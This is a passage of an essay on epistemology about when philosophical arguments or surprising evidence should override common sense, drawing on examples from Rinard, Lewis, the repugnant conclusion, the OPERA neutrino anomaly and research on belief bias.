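Susanna Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* (2013), replies that observations alone never overturn common sense. According to special relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the observer's motion. A rival theory, the neo-Lorentzian view, adds that one state of motion gives the true answer, but it makes exactly the same predictions, so no experiment can decide between them. Physicists prefer special relativity because it is simpler, and the claim that simpler theories deserve more credence is philosophical. Since this claim was strong enough to defeat the common-sense belief in a single time for everyone, Rinard concludes that a purely philosophical argument could defeat common sense too.

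She also denies that people should always keep whichever claim seems more obvious at first. Mathematicians, for example, kept the principle that two collections are the same size if their members pair off exactly, although it seems less obvious than the claim that there are more positive whole numbers than even ones. The two conflict because every positive whole number can be paired with its double (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on).

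Rinard shows that a philosophical premise can be stronger than a common-sense belief, but the belief about time was unusually weak, and she does not show that such a premise can be stronger than the belief that one has hands. If relativity is true, a driver travelling at 30 metres per second and a pedestrian will disagree by about three trillionths of a second over whether two events ten kilometres apart along the road were simultaneous. Nobody could notice that difference, so everyday experience was never good evidence against relativity. Rinard anticipates the objection that beliefs about hands are more secure. She imagines a person who wakes to find a ticker tape running across their vision, which says that they are a brain in a vat and then correctly predicts their experiences. She argues that this person should give up the belief that they have hands. That seems right, but largely because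 the predictions come true, as Kelly would expect. Rinard does not recommend scepticism, because she thinks that anyone who accepts it must come to doubt the complex reasoning that led them to it.

### Obvious claims that cannot all be true

In *Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense* (2021), Bryan Frances tries to prove, without help from science, that some piece of common sense is false. He counts a claim as commonsensical for a group if virtually everyone in the group who understands it well is strongly inclined to give it a high credence. His proof uses the sorites paradox, an old puzzle about vague words. The first claim is that anyone with less than one cent is not rich. The second is that if the first is true, then anyone with less than two cents is not rich. The list continues a cent at a time up to a trillion dollars, and ends with the claim that some people with less than a trillion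 dollars are rich. Each claim seems obvious, but together they lead to a contradiction. So philosophers are confident of something untrue, because either one of the claims is false, modus ponens sometimes fails, or a contradiction can be true.

Doulas and Welchance (2021), in *Against philosophical proofs against common sense*, answer that some claims in the middle of the list are not commonsensical. They argue that because nobody is sure whether a person in the grey area is rich, a step in the grey area deserves only a middling credence. This does not follow, since someone may have no idea whether a parcel arrived before noon and still be nearly certain that if it had not arrived by noon, it had not arrived by one second past. Suppose, as one theory of vagueness holds, that there is an exact but unknown line between rich and not rich, and that it could be anywhere between $100,000 and $10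 million. That range contains about a billion steps, and each has roughly one chance in a billion of being the false one. Philosophers can therefore be almost certain of each step while knowing that one is false, just as they can be almost certain that any given ticket in a large lottery will lose. Frances is right that a commonsensical claim is false, but such a small doubt about each one should not trouble Moore.

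Another of Frances's examples, the problem of the many, is harder to dismiss. A garden contains exactly one tree, which is made up of a collection of atoms. But countless other collections differ from that one by a few atoms and seem equally good candidates, and different collections should make up different trees. Frances sets this out as six claims that cannot all be true, so the probabilities a person gives to each being false must average at least one in six. Doulas and Welchance have a better reply to this sort of case, which is that Moore's followers can keep the tree and give up one of the theoretical claims about how atoms make up trees. Moore's followers defend claims that people of every period and culture accept, such as that things move or that here is a hand, and Doulas and Welchance know of no paradox built entirely from such claims.

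### Arguments that people can resist by denying the conclusion

Each side in these disputes can defend itself, but Jon Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, points out that this does not help a newcomer who has no opinion yet. One philosopher offers her a modus ponens, and another answers with a modus tollens. If both are being reasonable, their arguments give her no grounds for choosing. Williamson fears that very many philosophical arguments are like this, and he calls an argument a "pantomeme" if people can reasonably resist it just by denying its conclusion. Appeals to intuition or evidence do not help, because each side has its own. Mathematical proof usually establishes only what both sides already accept, that the theory implies the conclusion.

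One of his examples comes from his own work with colleagues. A goat farmer knows that the next kid has a 0.7 chance of being brown. Let F be some unrelated claim on which she has no evidence, and let f be her credence in it. If she learned that F is true, it would seem reasonable for her credence in a brown kid to stay at 0.7. If she learned only that F and "the kid is brown" are both true or both false, it would also seem reasonable for it to stay at 0.7. Because F is unrelated to the kid's colour, her credence that both are true is 0.7f and her credence that both are false is 0.3(1 − f). So the second judgment requires

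0.7f / [0.7f + 0.3(1 − f)] = 0.7,

which holds only if f = 0.5. Two harmless-looking judgments have led to a version of the principle of indifference, a disputed rule that people should give a credence of one half to a simple claim on which they have no evidence. Critics of the rule can say that one of the judgments must have been wrong.

Williamson's first remedy is to use surveys to find out which side's premises match ordinary standards of what is reasonable. He thinks these standards support the two judgments about the goat and do not support denying the principle of indifference, so the critics need a further argument. The example supports him less than he suggests. A farmer with a credence of 0.9 in F should raise her credence in a brown kid to about 0.95 on learning that the two claims are either both true or both false. The second judgment therefore looks harmless only to someone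 who already has a credence of one half in F. The remedy works better for Moore, since most people would find it unreasonable to deny that they know they have hands, and have no settled view on whether they know they are not brains in vats.

His other remedy is to give a vague idea in the argument an exact meaning that both sides can accept. Suppose a person's credence in a claim is the price they think fair for a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain would pay £1.20 for the two bets and get back £1 whatever the weather. If it is unreasonable to accept a certain loss, credences must obey the laws of probability. An opponent now has to offer a better account of credence and can't simply deny the conclusion.

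Williamson claims only that these remedies shift the burden of proof, and in some disputes they do not even do that. He argues that we should trust ordinary standards because they became established by helping people survive or reach other goals. That is a fair reason to trust them about hands and coins, but a poor one for subjects no one has had to deal with. Beebee (2018), in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, goes further and concludes from such standoffs that philosophy should stop aiming at knowledge.

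### The incredulous stare

David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as this one. On his view, donkeys could have talked because there is a world in which some donkeys do. He thought these worlds were the same kind of thing as ours and differed from it only in what goes on in them (deRosset 2023). Many people responded with what he called an incredulous stare, which Healy (2002) remembers as a look of sheer disbelief, perhaps mixed with ridicule, given without any counterargument.

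In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis accepted that his theory departs a long way from common opinion about what exists and that this counts seriously against it, but he thought its benefits outweighed this. Oberlin College's *Modal Realism* summarises his comparison with mathematics, where people accept a vast realm of sets because sets are so useful. Lewis argued that possible worlds are similarly useful for explaining what it means to say that something could or would have happened, and that no rival theory does nearly as well. *David Lewis on Ways Things Might Be* (Fisher, 2024) recounts that in earlier work he had argued from the way people already talk about "ways things might be".

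Yet Lewis also called himself a conservative. *David Lewis on his approach to philosophy* (Leiter, 2024) quotes a 1991 lecture in which Lewis asked what a philosopher should do if he discovers a proof that he is the pope. Lewis answered that he should look for the flaw and, if he cannot find one, conclude that the proof "has a flaw he cannot find". Some of Leiter's readers wondered how the same man could believe in talking donkeys. One reader replied that in ordinary speech "there are no talking donkeys" is about this world, so it remains true on Lewis's theory. This is a fair defence of the sentence, but Lewis admitted that his theory conflicts with common opinion. According to the University of Manchester (2018), he wanted philosophers to give up any theory that they could not believe in their most common-sensical moments, and he evidently could believe his own.

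The incredulous stare shows that people give Lewis's other worlds a low credence, but not why. Never having met a talking donkey is no reason for doubt, because his worlds are cut off from each other and nobody would have met one even if he were right. The better reason is that his theory adds an enormous number of things to what exists. As Lewis saw, how much this should count depends on whether another theory can offer the same benefits without them.

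### Comparing a theory with its rivals

Lewis's approach suggests that strangeness counts against a theory only if some rival avoids it. If the odds between two theories are 3:1, and each turns out to have an implication that makes it ten times less credible, the odds between them are still 3:1.

The rule must also allow for theories that nobody has thought of. Suppose three known theories have a credence of 0.3 each, and 0.1 is left for an unknown one. If strange implications make each known theory ten times less credible relative to the unknown one, the known theories end with about 0.16 each and the unknown one with about 0.53. The known theories are still equally credible, but a person should now be much less confident in each of them. Strangeness leaves credences unchanged only if every possible theory is equally strange. The sorites paradox comes close to this, because any account of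 vagueness must, as a matter of logic, reject something that seems obvious.

In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel similarly argues that every well-developed theory of how minds relate to matter is bizarre, meaning contrary to common sense. Idealists deny that matter exists outside minds. Dualists, who believe in immaterial minds, have to say which animals have them and whether an immaterial mind can move a physical arm. Materialists hold that minds are entirely physical, and Schwitzgebel argued in a later paper that they should probably accept that the United States is conscious, since its citizens are organised in many of the ways that materialists think make a brain conscious. If he is right, nobody can reject materialism merely because it has a bizarre implication.

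How far this holds depends on why all the theories are bizarre. If philosophers just haven't found a sensible one yet, an undiscovered theory may be better. Schwitzgebel suggests that common sense about the mind is inconsistent, in which case no theory could fit all of it. Even then, some theories might be much stranger than others.

Quantum mechanics is a clearer case. Physicists describe a particle with a wave function, which changes over time according to Schrödinger's equation. If a particle's wave function is spread over a left path and a right path, the equation implies that a detector will end up in a combination of "left" and "right". But physicists only ever see one or the other. Tim Maudlin's *Three Measurement Problems* (1995) shows that three natural claims cannot all be true: the wave function is a complete description, it always obeys an equation of this kind, and each measurement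 has a single result. Each of the main theories rejects one of these claims.

| Claim given up | Theory | Strange implication |
|---|---|---|
| The wave function is a complete description | David Bohm's | A particle's motion can depend instantly on particles far away |
| It always obeys the equation | Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber's | Each particle's wave function collapses at random, about once every few hundred million years |
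| Each measurement has a single result | Hugh Everett's | Every result occurs, each in its own branch of the world |

Someone who rejects Everett's theory because it is strange has to compare it with other strange theories, including Bohm's, which contains the kind of influence at a distance that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen refused to accept in 1935. The theories may not be equally strange, and many physicists find a multitude of worlds harder to accept than influence at a distance.

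Everett also had to answer the physicist Bryce DeWitt, who objected in 1957 that he could tell by introspection that he did not branch. In a note added to his paper that year, Everett replied that people had once objected to Copernicus that they could not feel the earth move. Newton's physics later showed that they would not feel it even if it did move. Everett argued that his theory likewise predicts that an observer in each branch will see one result and notice no branching. Not noticing any branching is therefore equally probable whether his theory is true or false, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for or against the theory.

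This reply removes an objection without adding any support. A brain in a vat would also seem to see two hands, and few people take that as a reason to believe they are in a vat. The case for Everett's theory has to rest on other grounds, chiefly that it uses Schrödinger's equation without additions or exceptions. The theory also has to explain what a probability of 0.9 means when every result is certain to occur, a difficulty that has nothing to do with strangeness.

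### The repugnant conclusion

In ethics, surprising predictions can't rescue an unlikely theory, and philosophers test general principles mostly against their judgments about cases. The best-known example in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the total view, one population is better than another if it contains more total welfare. Ten billion people with excellent lives, at 100 units of welfare each, have one trillion units. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 1 unit each, have two trillion, so the total view ranks them higher. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many philosophers reject the total view because of it. The name expresses both a dislike of the conclusion and a judgment that it is false.

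The obvious rivals also have unpleasant implications. If we go by average welfare and everyone alive is in torment at −100, creating more people in torment at −90 makes things better because it raises the average. Or suppose a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some level, say 10. A thousand people at 5, whose lives are worth living, then count as −5 each, or −5,000 in all, and one person in torment at −100 counts as −110. So it would be better to create the tormented person than the thousand.

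Parfit also showed how to reach the repugnant conclusion without starting from the total view. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare level of 100. We then raise them all to 101 and add ten billion others at 50. It is hard to see how this makes things worse, since everyone who already existed is better off and the new people have good lives. Now suppose all twenty billion are at 80 instead. Total and average welfare are higher and welfare is more equally distributed, so this seems better still. If so, a population of twenty billion at 80 is better than one of ten billion at 100, and further steps of the same kind lead to a vast population with lives barely worth living.

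To avoid the repugnant conclusion, a person must deny at least one of three principles: that the first change makes things no worse, that the second makes them better, and that "better than" carries over from step to step. These principles and the rejection of the conclusion cannot all be true, so the probabilities that a consistent person gives to each of the four being false must average at least 25%. Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain short lists of conditions, each of which seems compelling.

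Many philosophers handle such conflicts by what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They adjust principles to fit their judgments about cases, and judgments to fit principles, until the two agree. The method does not determine which of them should change. Gwern describes someone who would pay $3 to clean the oil off one bird in front of them, but nothing to clean thousands of birds far away. They could become consistent by paying for the distant birds or by refusing to pay for the near one.

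A reason to trust either the judgment or the principle more can favour one adjustment over another. Michael Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), argues that people cannot grasp very large numbers, so their judgment about trillions of lives is less reliable than the principles it conflicts with. But applying the principle that "better than" carries over through a long series of steps also takes people far beyond the cases that made it seem obvious. In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers and economists, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agreed that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough by itself to show that a theory is inadequate, but they did not agree on whether the conclusion is true.

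## When a strange conclusion points to a hidden mistake

People can know that an argument has gone wrong before they know where. Take two equal numbers, a = b, neither of them zero. Multiplying both sides by a gives a² = ab, and subtracting b² gives a² − b² = ab − b². Both sides factorise:

(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)

Cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1. A reader may find every line convincing and still be certain that one of them is wrong. The mistake is cancelling (a − b), which is zero, but the reader can reject the proof without finding it.

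A conclusion that is only improbable gives a weaker reason to suspect a mistake. Hume applied this to testimony in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). If someone reports that a dead man came back to life, Hume asks which would be the greater miracle, that the report is false or that the man revived, and he rejects the greater. He can do this without explaining how the witness went wrong. He adds that people enjoy stories of wonders and eagerly repeat them, so they often report miracles that never happened.

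Hume's test needs some care, because people rightly believe reports of very improbable events every day. Suppose a newspaper misprints one lottery result in a hundred, and there are ten million possible numbers. Any particular number has a one in ten million chance of winning, but a reader who sees it in the paper should be about 99% sure that it won, because a misprint would almost certainly have produced some other number. A witness who invents or misremembers a marvel, by contrast, is quite likely to come up with a resurrection. The two reports differ in how probable each would be if it were false. Arguments differ in the same way. A slip in a long sum could lead to almost any answer, but someone who sets out to defend a strange conclusion will reach it whether or not it is true.

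### The chance that the argument is wrong

When an expert calculates a probability, the result depends on the calculation being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this explicit. Let X be some event and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at only one in a thousand. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

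The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments also have more steps that could contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, used about 30 steps to put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. Even if each step had only one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, there would be a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. The analysis had relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence, but nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected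 estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, which supported the original conclusion despite the flaw in the argument.

The formula does not supply a value for P(A), and a strange conclusion can affect what that value should be. Suppose someone judges an argument 80% likely to be sound from its steps alone, and on independent grounds thinks its conclusion is 1% likely to be true. A sound argument can't have a false conclusion, so they have to rule out that combination, as the bridge inspector did with her formula. Doing so lowers the probability that the argument is sound to about 4% and raises the probability that the conclusion is true to about 5%.

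Both have moved. The conclusion is five times as credible as before, and the argument has gone from probably sound to almost certainly flawed, though nobody has found anything wrong with it. Someone who put the original 80% into the formula would have given the conclusion a credence of 80%, and so would have ignored their own reasons for doubting it. (That would be correct only if those reasons would lose their force if the argument were sound, as the record of steel bridges did for the alloy bridge.)

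Checking the argument for mistakes can reverse this. Suppose a competent reader, who would catch nine in ten faulty arguments and never reject a sound one, checks it and finds nothing wrong. The odds that the argument is sound then rise tenfold. The table shows the effect of this check, of further checks, and of a separate argument for the same conclusion that also looks 80% likely to be sound.

| Evidence | Argument sound | Conclusion true |
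|---|---|---|
| The argument alone | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| One successful check | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Two independent checks | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three independent checks | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| No check, but a second independent argument | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A conclusion with a credence of 1% can become very credible after a few good checks, but only if the checks are independent. If two readers learned the subject from the same textbook, and the mistake is in the textbook, the second reader's check adds almost nothing.

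Ord and colleagues praise a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because it gave three arguments, and its conclusion would fail only if all three did. The first was that any tiny black holes the machine produced would evaporate. The second was that if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown such black holes to be harmless. The third was that even if both of those arguments were wrong, black holes dangerous to the Earth would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

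### Which assumption to blame

People can know that there is a mistake without knowing where it is. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that physicists never test a theory by itself. They derive a prediction from the theory together with assumptions about instruments, background conditions and other theories, so when the prediction fails, they can deduce only that something in the set is false.

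Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, uses probabilities to spread the blame. One of his cases concerns the moon, which seemed to be very gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace had apparently explained this with Newton's theory, but in the nineteenth century John Couch Adams found an error in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. The prediction also relied on an auxiliary assumption, that influences such as tidal friction did not noticeably change the rate at which the Earth turns. (If the Earth slows down, days get longer, and the moon appears to speed up.)

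Dorling supposes that an astronomer of the time gave Newton's theory a credence of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6, and treated them as independent. If both were true, the observations would not have come out as they did. If the auxiliary assumption was false, the observations were about equally probable whether or not Newton was right, because an unknown disturbance could account for them either way. The remaining possibility is that Newton was wrong and the assumption true. Dorling thinks that only about 2% of the probability of Newton being wrong belonged to rivals that would have produced an effect of this kind. The relative weights are then:

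| Newton's theory | Auxiliary assumption | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0 |
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.0012 |

Dividing by the total, 0.4012, gives Newton's theory a probability of 89.7%, barely lower than before, and the auxiliary assumption 0.3%, a steep drop. Astronomers reacted in much this way, and tides do slow the Earth's rotation.

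Newton's theory loses less than the auxiliary assumption even if the astronomer trusted it less to begin with. When Dorling swaps the starting credences, giving Newton's theory 0.6 and the assumption 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption still falls to 0.07. The theory is protected because its rivals could not explain the moon's motion either. If every rival had predicted the observations, then with the original credences Newton's theory would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.78. With a newly discovered implication, the better supported belief always loses less, because the implication only rules out one combination of beliefs. An observation can also count against some of the other combinations.

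Dorling acknowledges that he had to guess the astronomers' credences. His result holds for a wide range of guesses, but it depends mostly on the 2% figure, which includes a guess about rival theories that nobody had yet proposed.

### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011, physicists had to decide whether to blame a very successful theory or an assumption about their equipment. The OPERA experiment timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, as they travelled 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. According to CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011), they arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The team put the statistical uncertainty at 6.9 nanoseconds and the uncertainty from the equipment at 7.4. Combined in the usual way, these give an expected error of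 about 10 nanoseconds, a sixth of the measured discrepancy. If the error estimates were right, chance would produce a result that early about once in a billion tries.

Few physicists believed OPERA's result. Jim Al-Khalili of the University of Surrey offered to eat his shorts on live television if it was right, and even OPERA's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, called it "crazy", as National Geographic (2011) reported. Physicists also had evidence against it. In Scientific American's *Faster-Than-Light Neutrinos?*, Steven Weinberg cited plentiful evidence that other particles never travel faster than light, and Martin Rees and Lawrence Krauss cited a supernova that astronomers saw in 1987. Its neutrinos and light reached the Earth at nearly the same time, but at the speed OPERA had measured, the neutrinos would have arrived about four years early. Rees acknowledged that the supernova's neutrinos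 had much less energy than CERN's, so their speeds might differ. Krauss replied that no sensible relationship between speed and energy would fit the observations.

None of them knew what was wrong with the experiment, but they didn't need to know that to doubt the result. Suppose that before the announcement, a physicist had put the chance of a hidden timing fault of about the right size at one in 1,000, and the chance that neutrinos really travel that fast at one in 100,000. Both were improbable, but after the announcement the fault was still a hundred times more probable. The one-in-a-billion figure did not affect this comparison, because it was calculated on the assumption that there was no hidden fault.

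The OPERA team had already spent months looking for a mistake. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, a press release with later updates, describes a further test that autumn. In the original experiment, each burst of protons that produced the neutrinos lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, so nobody could tell exactly when a given neutrino had set out. The team repeated the measurement with pulses only three nanoseconds long, detected about 20 neutrinos, and got the same result. This ruled out a mistake about the departure times, but it was weaker confirmation than it looked, because the arrival times still came from the same equipment.

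In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), which the team later corrected, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues describe how they found a timing fault in the experiment. An optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long carried a time signal from a satellite receiver on the surface to the experiment's main clock underground. In December 2011 the team measured the delay in this fibre again and found it 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. The fibre was not properly connected, so less light reached the clock and its electronics responded late. This made the clock run behind, so it recorded the neutrinos as arriving too early. The clock also ticked slightly too fast, which partly cancelled the error. Reich (2012), in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*, reports that the two faults together came to around 60 nanoseconds.

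The team still had to show that the connection had been loose while they were collecting the data. They used muons from cosmic rays, some of which passed through OPERA and then through LVD, another detector 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' clocks had jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when the team fixed the connection. The loose fibre had therefore affected every neutrino in the analysis, including those in the repeat test. After correction, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, which was within the uncertainty. Meanwhile, ICARUS, an experiment in the same laboratory with its own timing system, had found seven neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. These seven were a better check than the 20 in OPERA's repeat test, because they did not depend on the same fibre.

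CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said that the final result was "what we all expected deep down". That expectation was correct, but such expectations can distort research as well as protect it. If the neutrinos had seemed to arrive on time, the team would have had much less reason to recheck the fibre, even though a loose connection could just as easily have hidden a real effect. Scientists who look for faults only in surprising results will accept too many mistaken results that match their expectations. They may also see faults in surprising results that are correct, as Eddington did with Chandrasekhar's limit.

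### Checking only what seems wrong

Something similar seems to happen when people judge arguments in the laboratory. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives this example:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, the premises could still be true, but the conclusion would be false. People often accept this argument but usually reject another of the same form, which concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive.

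Psychologists call this tendency belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked people to judge short arguments of this kind. The blog post Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) gives the percentages who accepted them:

| Conclusion | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 92% | 92% |
| Unbelievable | 46% | 8% |

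More than half the time, people rejected a valid argument because they did not believe its conclusion. This can be reasonable, since someone who thinks the premises are true and the conclusion false should suspect the reasoning. But an unbelievable conclusion can also come from a false premise, and then it is no evidence of bad logic. People also accepted 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which is harder to defend because a bad argument can easily have a true conclusion.

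The figures also suggest that people paid attention to logic only when they disliked the conclusion. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this the "selective scrutiny" explanation in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. A rival explanation is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and rely on belief when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion. Another possibility, raised in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, is that some people judge by logic and others by belief, and the averages combine the two groups.

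Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, discuss a challenge from Chad Dube and others, who argued that the apparent difference in logical skill could come from the way researchers measured it. Suppose people accept an argument when it seems valid enough to them. If they are strict, they might accept 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones. If they are much less strict but just as good at telling the two apart, a standard model gives about 99% and 84%. The gap shrinks from 38 points to 15 because they accept nearly everything. On this view, believable conclusions make people less strict, but not necessarily worse at logic. Either way, people accept more arguments when they already believe the conclusion.

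Strange claims also affect how much people trust whoever makes them. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) had 131 people rate speakers' reliability from 0 to 10, before and after reading something each speaker had said. For a severe cough, for example, a nurse might recommend plenty to drink (expected) or valium (unexpected). Unexpected claims lowered the speakers' ratings by 1.12 points on average, and expected ones raised them by 0.45. When the researchers repeated this with 79 people recruited online, unexpected claims lowered the ratings by only 0.2, too little to distinguish from no effect.

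In a third experiment, 416 people read an expected or unexpected claim and then rated how convincing they found a different claim from the same speaker, such as the nurse saying that a new drug prevents heart attacks. The researchers did not mention reliability. Participants found the second claim 0.64 points less convincing if the first had been unexpected. So people seem to lower their trust in a source slightly, even without being asked to.

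Trusting people less after they make an unexpected claim makes sense when the earlier expectations were well founded. Somebody who recommends valium for a cough probably knows less about medicine. But participants knew only that the unexpected claims sounded unlikely, not that they were false. As Collins and colleagues point out, people who distrust anyone with surprising opinions will discount the evidence those people offer, and opposing groups may come to disagree even more. An expert who is right about one strange thing may also lose the credibility to persuade people of another.

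### Refusing arguments that one cannot fault

Some people go further and refuse to be persuaded by whole classes of argument. Scott Alexander defends this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revisionist account of ancient history and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so at least some of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones and should believe the professors.

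Alexander's reasoning is sound, though limited. If false arguments in some field convince a person as often as true ones do, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and they should keep their original credence. He thinks most people are in this position most of the time, and that refusing to believe anything "weird" protects them from swindlers, quack medicine and terrorist recruiters.

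He also says that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right, but that does not follow. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a credence of 1% at 1%, which may be enough to justify asking somebody competent to check the argument.

The main drawback of the policy is that it also blocks correct arguments. A person who gives a true but strange conclusion a credence of 1%, and ignores every argument for it, will stay at 1% however good the arguments become. What sounds weird also depends on where a person grew up. Slate Star Codex notes that in some circles it is weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Alexander accepts that people who never learned to refuse arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. Everyone else relies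 on them to make such discoveries and on experts to recognize them.

A person can reduce this drawback without becoming any better at judging arguments. Alexander's reason for ignoring a convincing argument applies only to his own sense of being convinced, not to a prediction that comes true or a check by someone who would very probably have found a mistake. A reader could see that OPERA's result needed a measurement with different clocks without following the details of its timing system. The same reader could not have found the loose fibre, but could still understand that the result was in doubt when ICARUS's neutrinos arrived on time.

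## What the feeling that something is absurd responds to

The bridge inspector based her credence of 0.1 on a record of similar bridges. People rarely have such a record when they judge a strange implication. They give it a low credence because it feels absurd, so the calculations in the earlier sections are often only as reliable as that feeling.

### Judging by resemblance

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, suggested that the feeling of absurdity is the reverse of the representativeness heuristic, in which people often judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. The less an event resembles what usually happens, the less likely it seems. His examples of events that seem absurd include eggs unscrambling themselves, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking.

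In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) give an example of how resemblance can mislead. Julie, who is about to graduate, could read fluently when she was four. Most people guess that her grades are as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to later grades, so the best guess is much closer to the average. People answer an easier question (how impressive was her reading?) instead of the hard one (what are her grades?). Similarly, someone who calls a claim absurd may have judged how much it differs from their experience rather than how probable it is.

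The two often go together, since unusual things are by definition rare. But resemblance also depends on what one compares the claim with. In 1913 the American inventor Lee de Forest faced fraud charges for selling shares on the promise that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic, which his accusers called absurd. Speaking across an ocean was unlike ordinary conversation, but radio had already carried telegraph signals that far. Engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris in 1915.

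Yudkowsky also suspects that people react more strongly to absurd claims when they could lose something by believing them. Someone who says they saw a little blue man in the street is odd, but someone who says a little blue man will bring you gold if you hand over your wallet is alarming. He wonders whether this is why predictions about technology provoke such violent objections. He offers no evidence, but if he is right, the feeling of absurdity depends partly on how much people could lose by being wrong, which doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

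### When the feeling misleads

Yudkowsky describes three situations in which the feeling leads people astray. In one, they know a law that gives the answer. For example, a party balloon that holds 14 litres must rise, because it displaces about 17 grams of air while its helium and rubber weigh only about 5 grams. Its rise seems absurd when compared with the behaviour of most objects, which fall when released, but anyone who can do the calculation no longer needs that comparison.

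People also sometimes ignore abstract evidence, such as a statistical study, because the result sounds wrong. Yudkowsky's example is research suggesting that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health, which people reject because they know that medicine cures diseases. Researchers dispute that finding, and a few studies should not overturn a well-supported belief. But the finding hardly conflicts with the belief, since medicine could cure many diseases even if extra health spending in a rich country achieved nothing.

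The feeling also misleads when the familiar pattern ends during the forecast period. Yudkowsky thinks this is normal over fifty years, though deeper regularities survive. He says that, as far as anyone knows, no twentieth-century event, however absurd it would have seemed in 1850, broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already had by then. One reader objected that nuclear reactions did break the 1850 version of the law, and that physicists saved it by counting mass as a form of energy. Another replied that nobody has studied which patterns last, and for how long, well enough to support such a strong statement about the future.

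### When to stop asking questions

A person who knows of a relevant law or study can use it instead of the feeling that something is absurd. Someone who doesn't has to decide whether to look for one. Scott Alexander discusses this in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had mocked Neom, a planned Saudi development with a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader was unhappy that his main argument was that the idea was absurd. Alexander acknowledged that many people find some of his own beliefs absurd, such as that there is a multiverse.

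His defence was that every argument relies on a judgment of absurdity somewhere. Suppose he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. This would be a problem only if the Saudis couldn't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could study Saudi construction costs to show that they can't, but he would still be assuming that they aren't hiding some amazing building technology. Questioning every assumption would take forever, but someone who questions none may reject evolution because it seems obvious to them that monkeys can't turn into humans.

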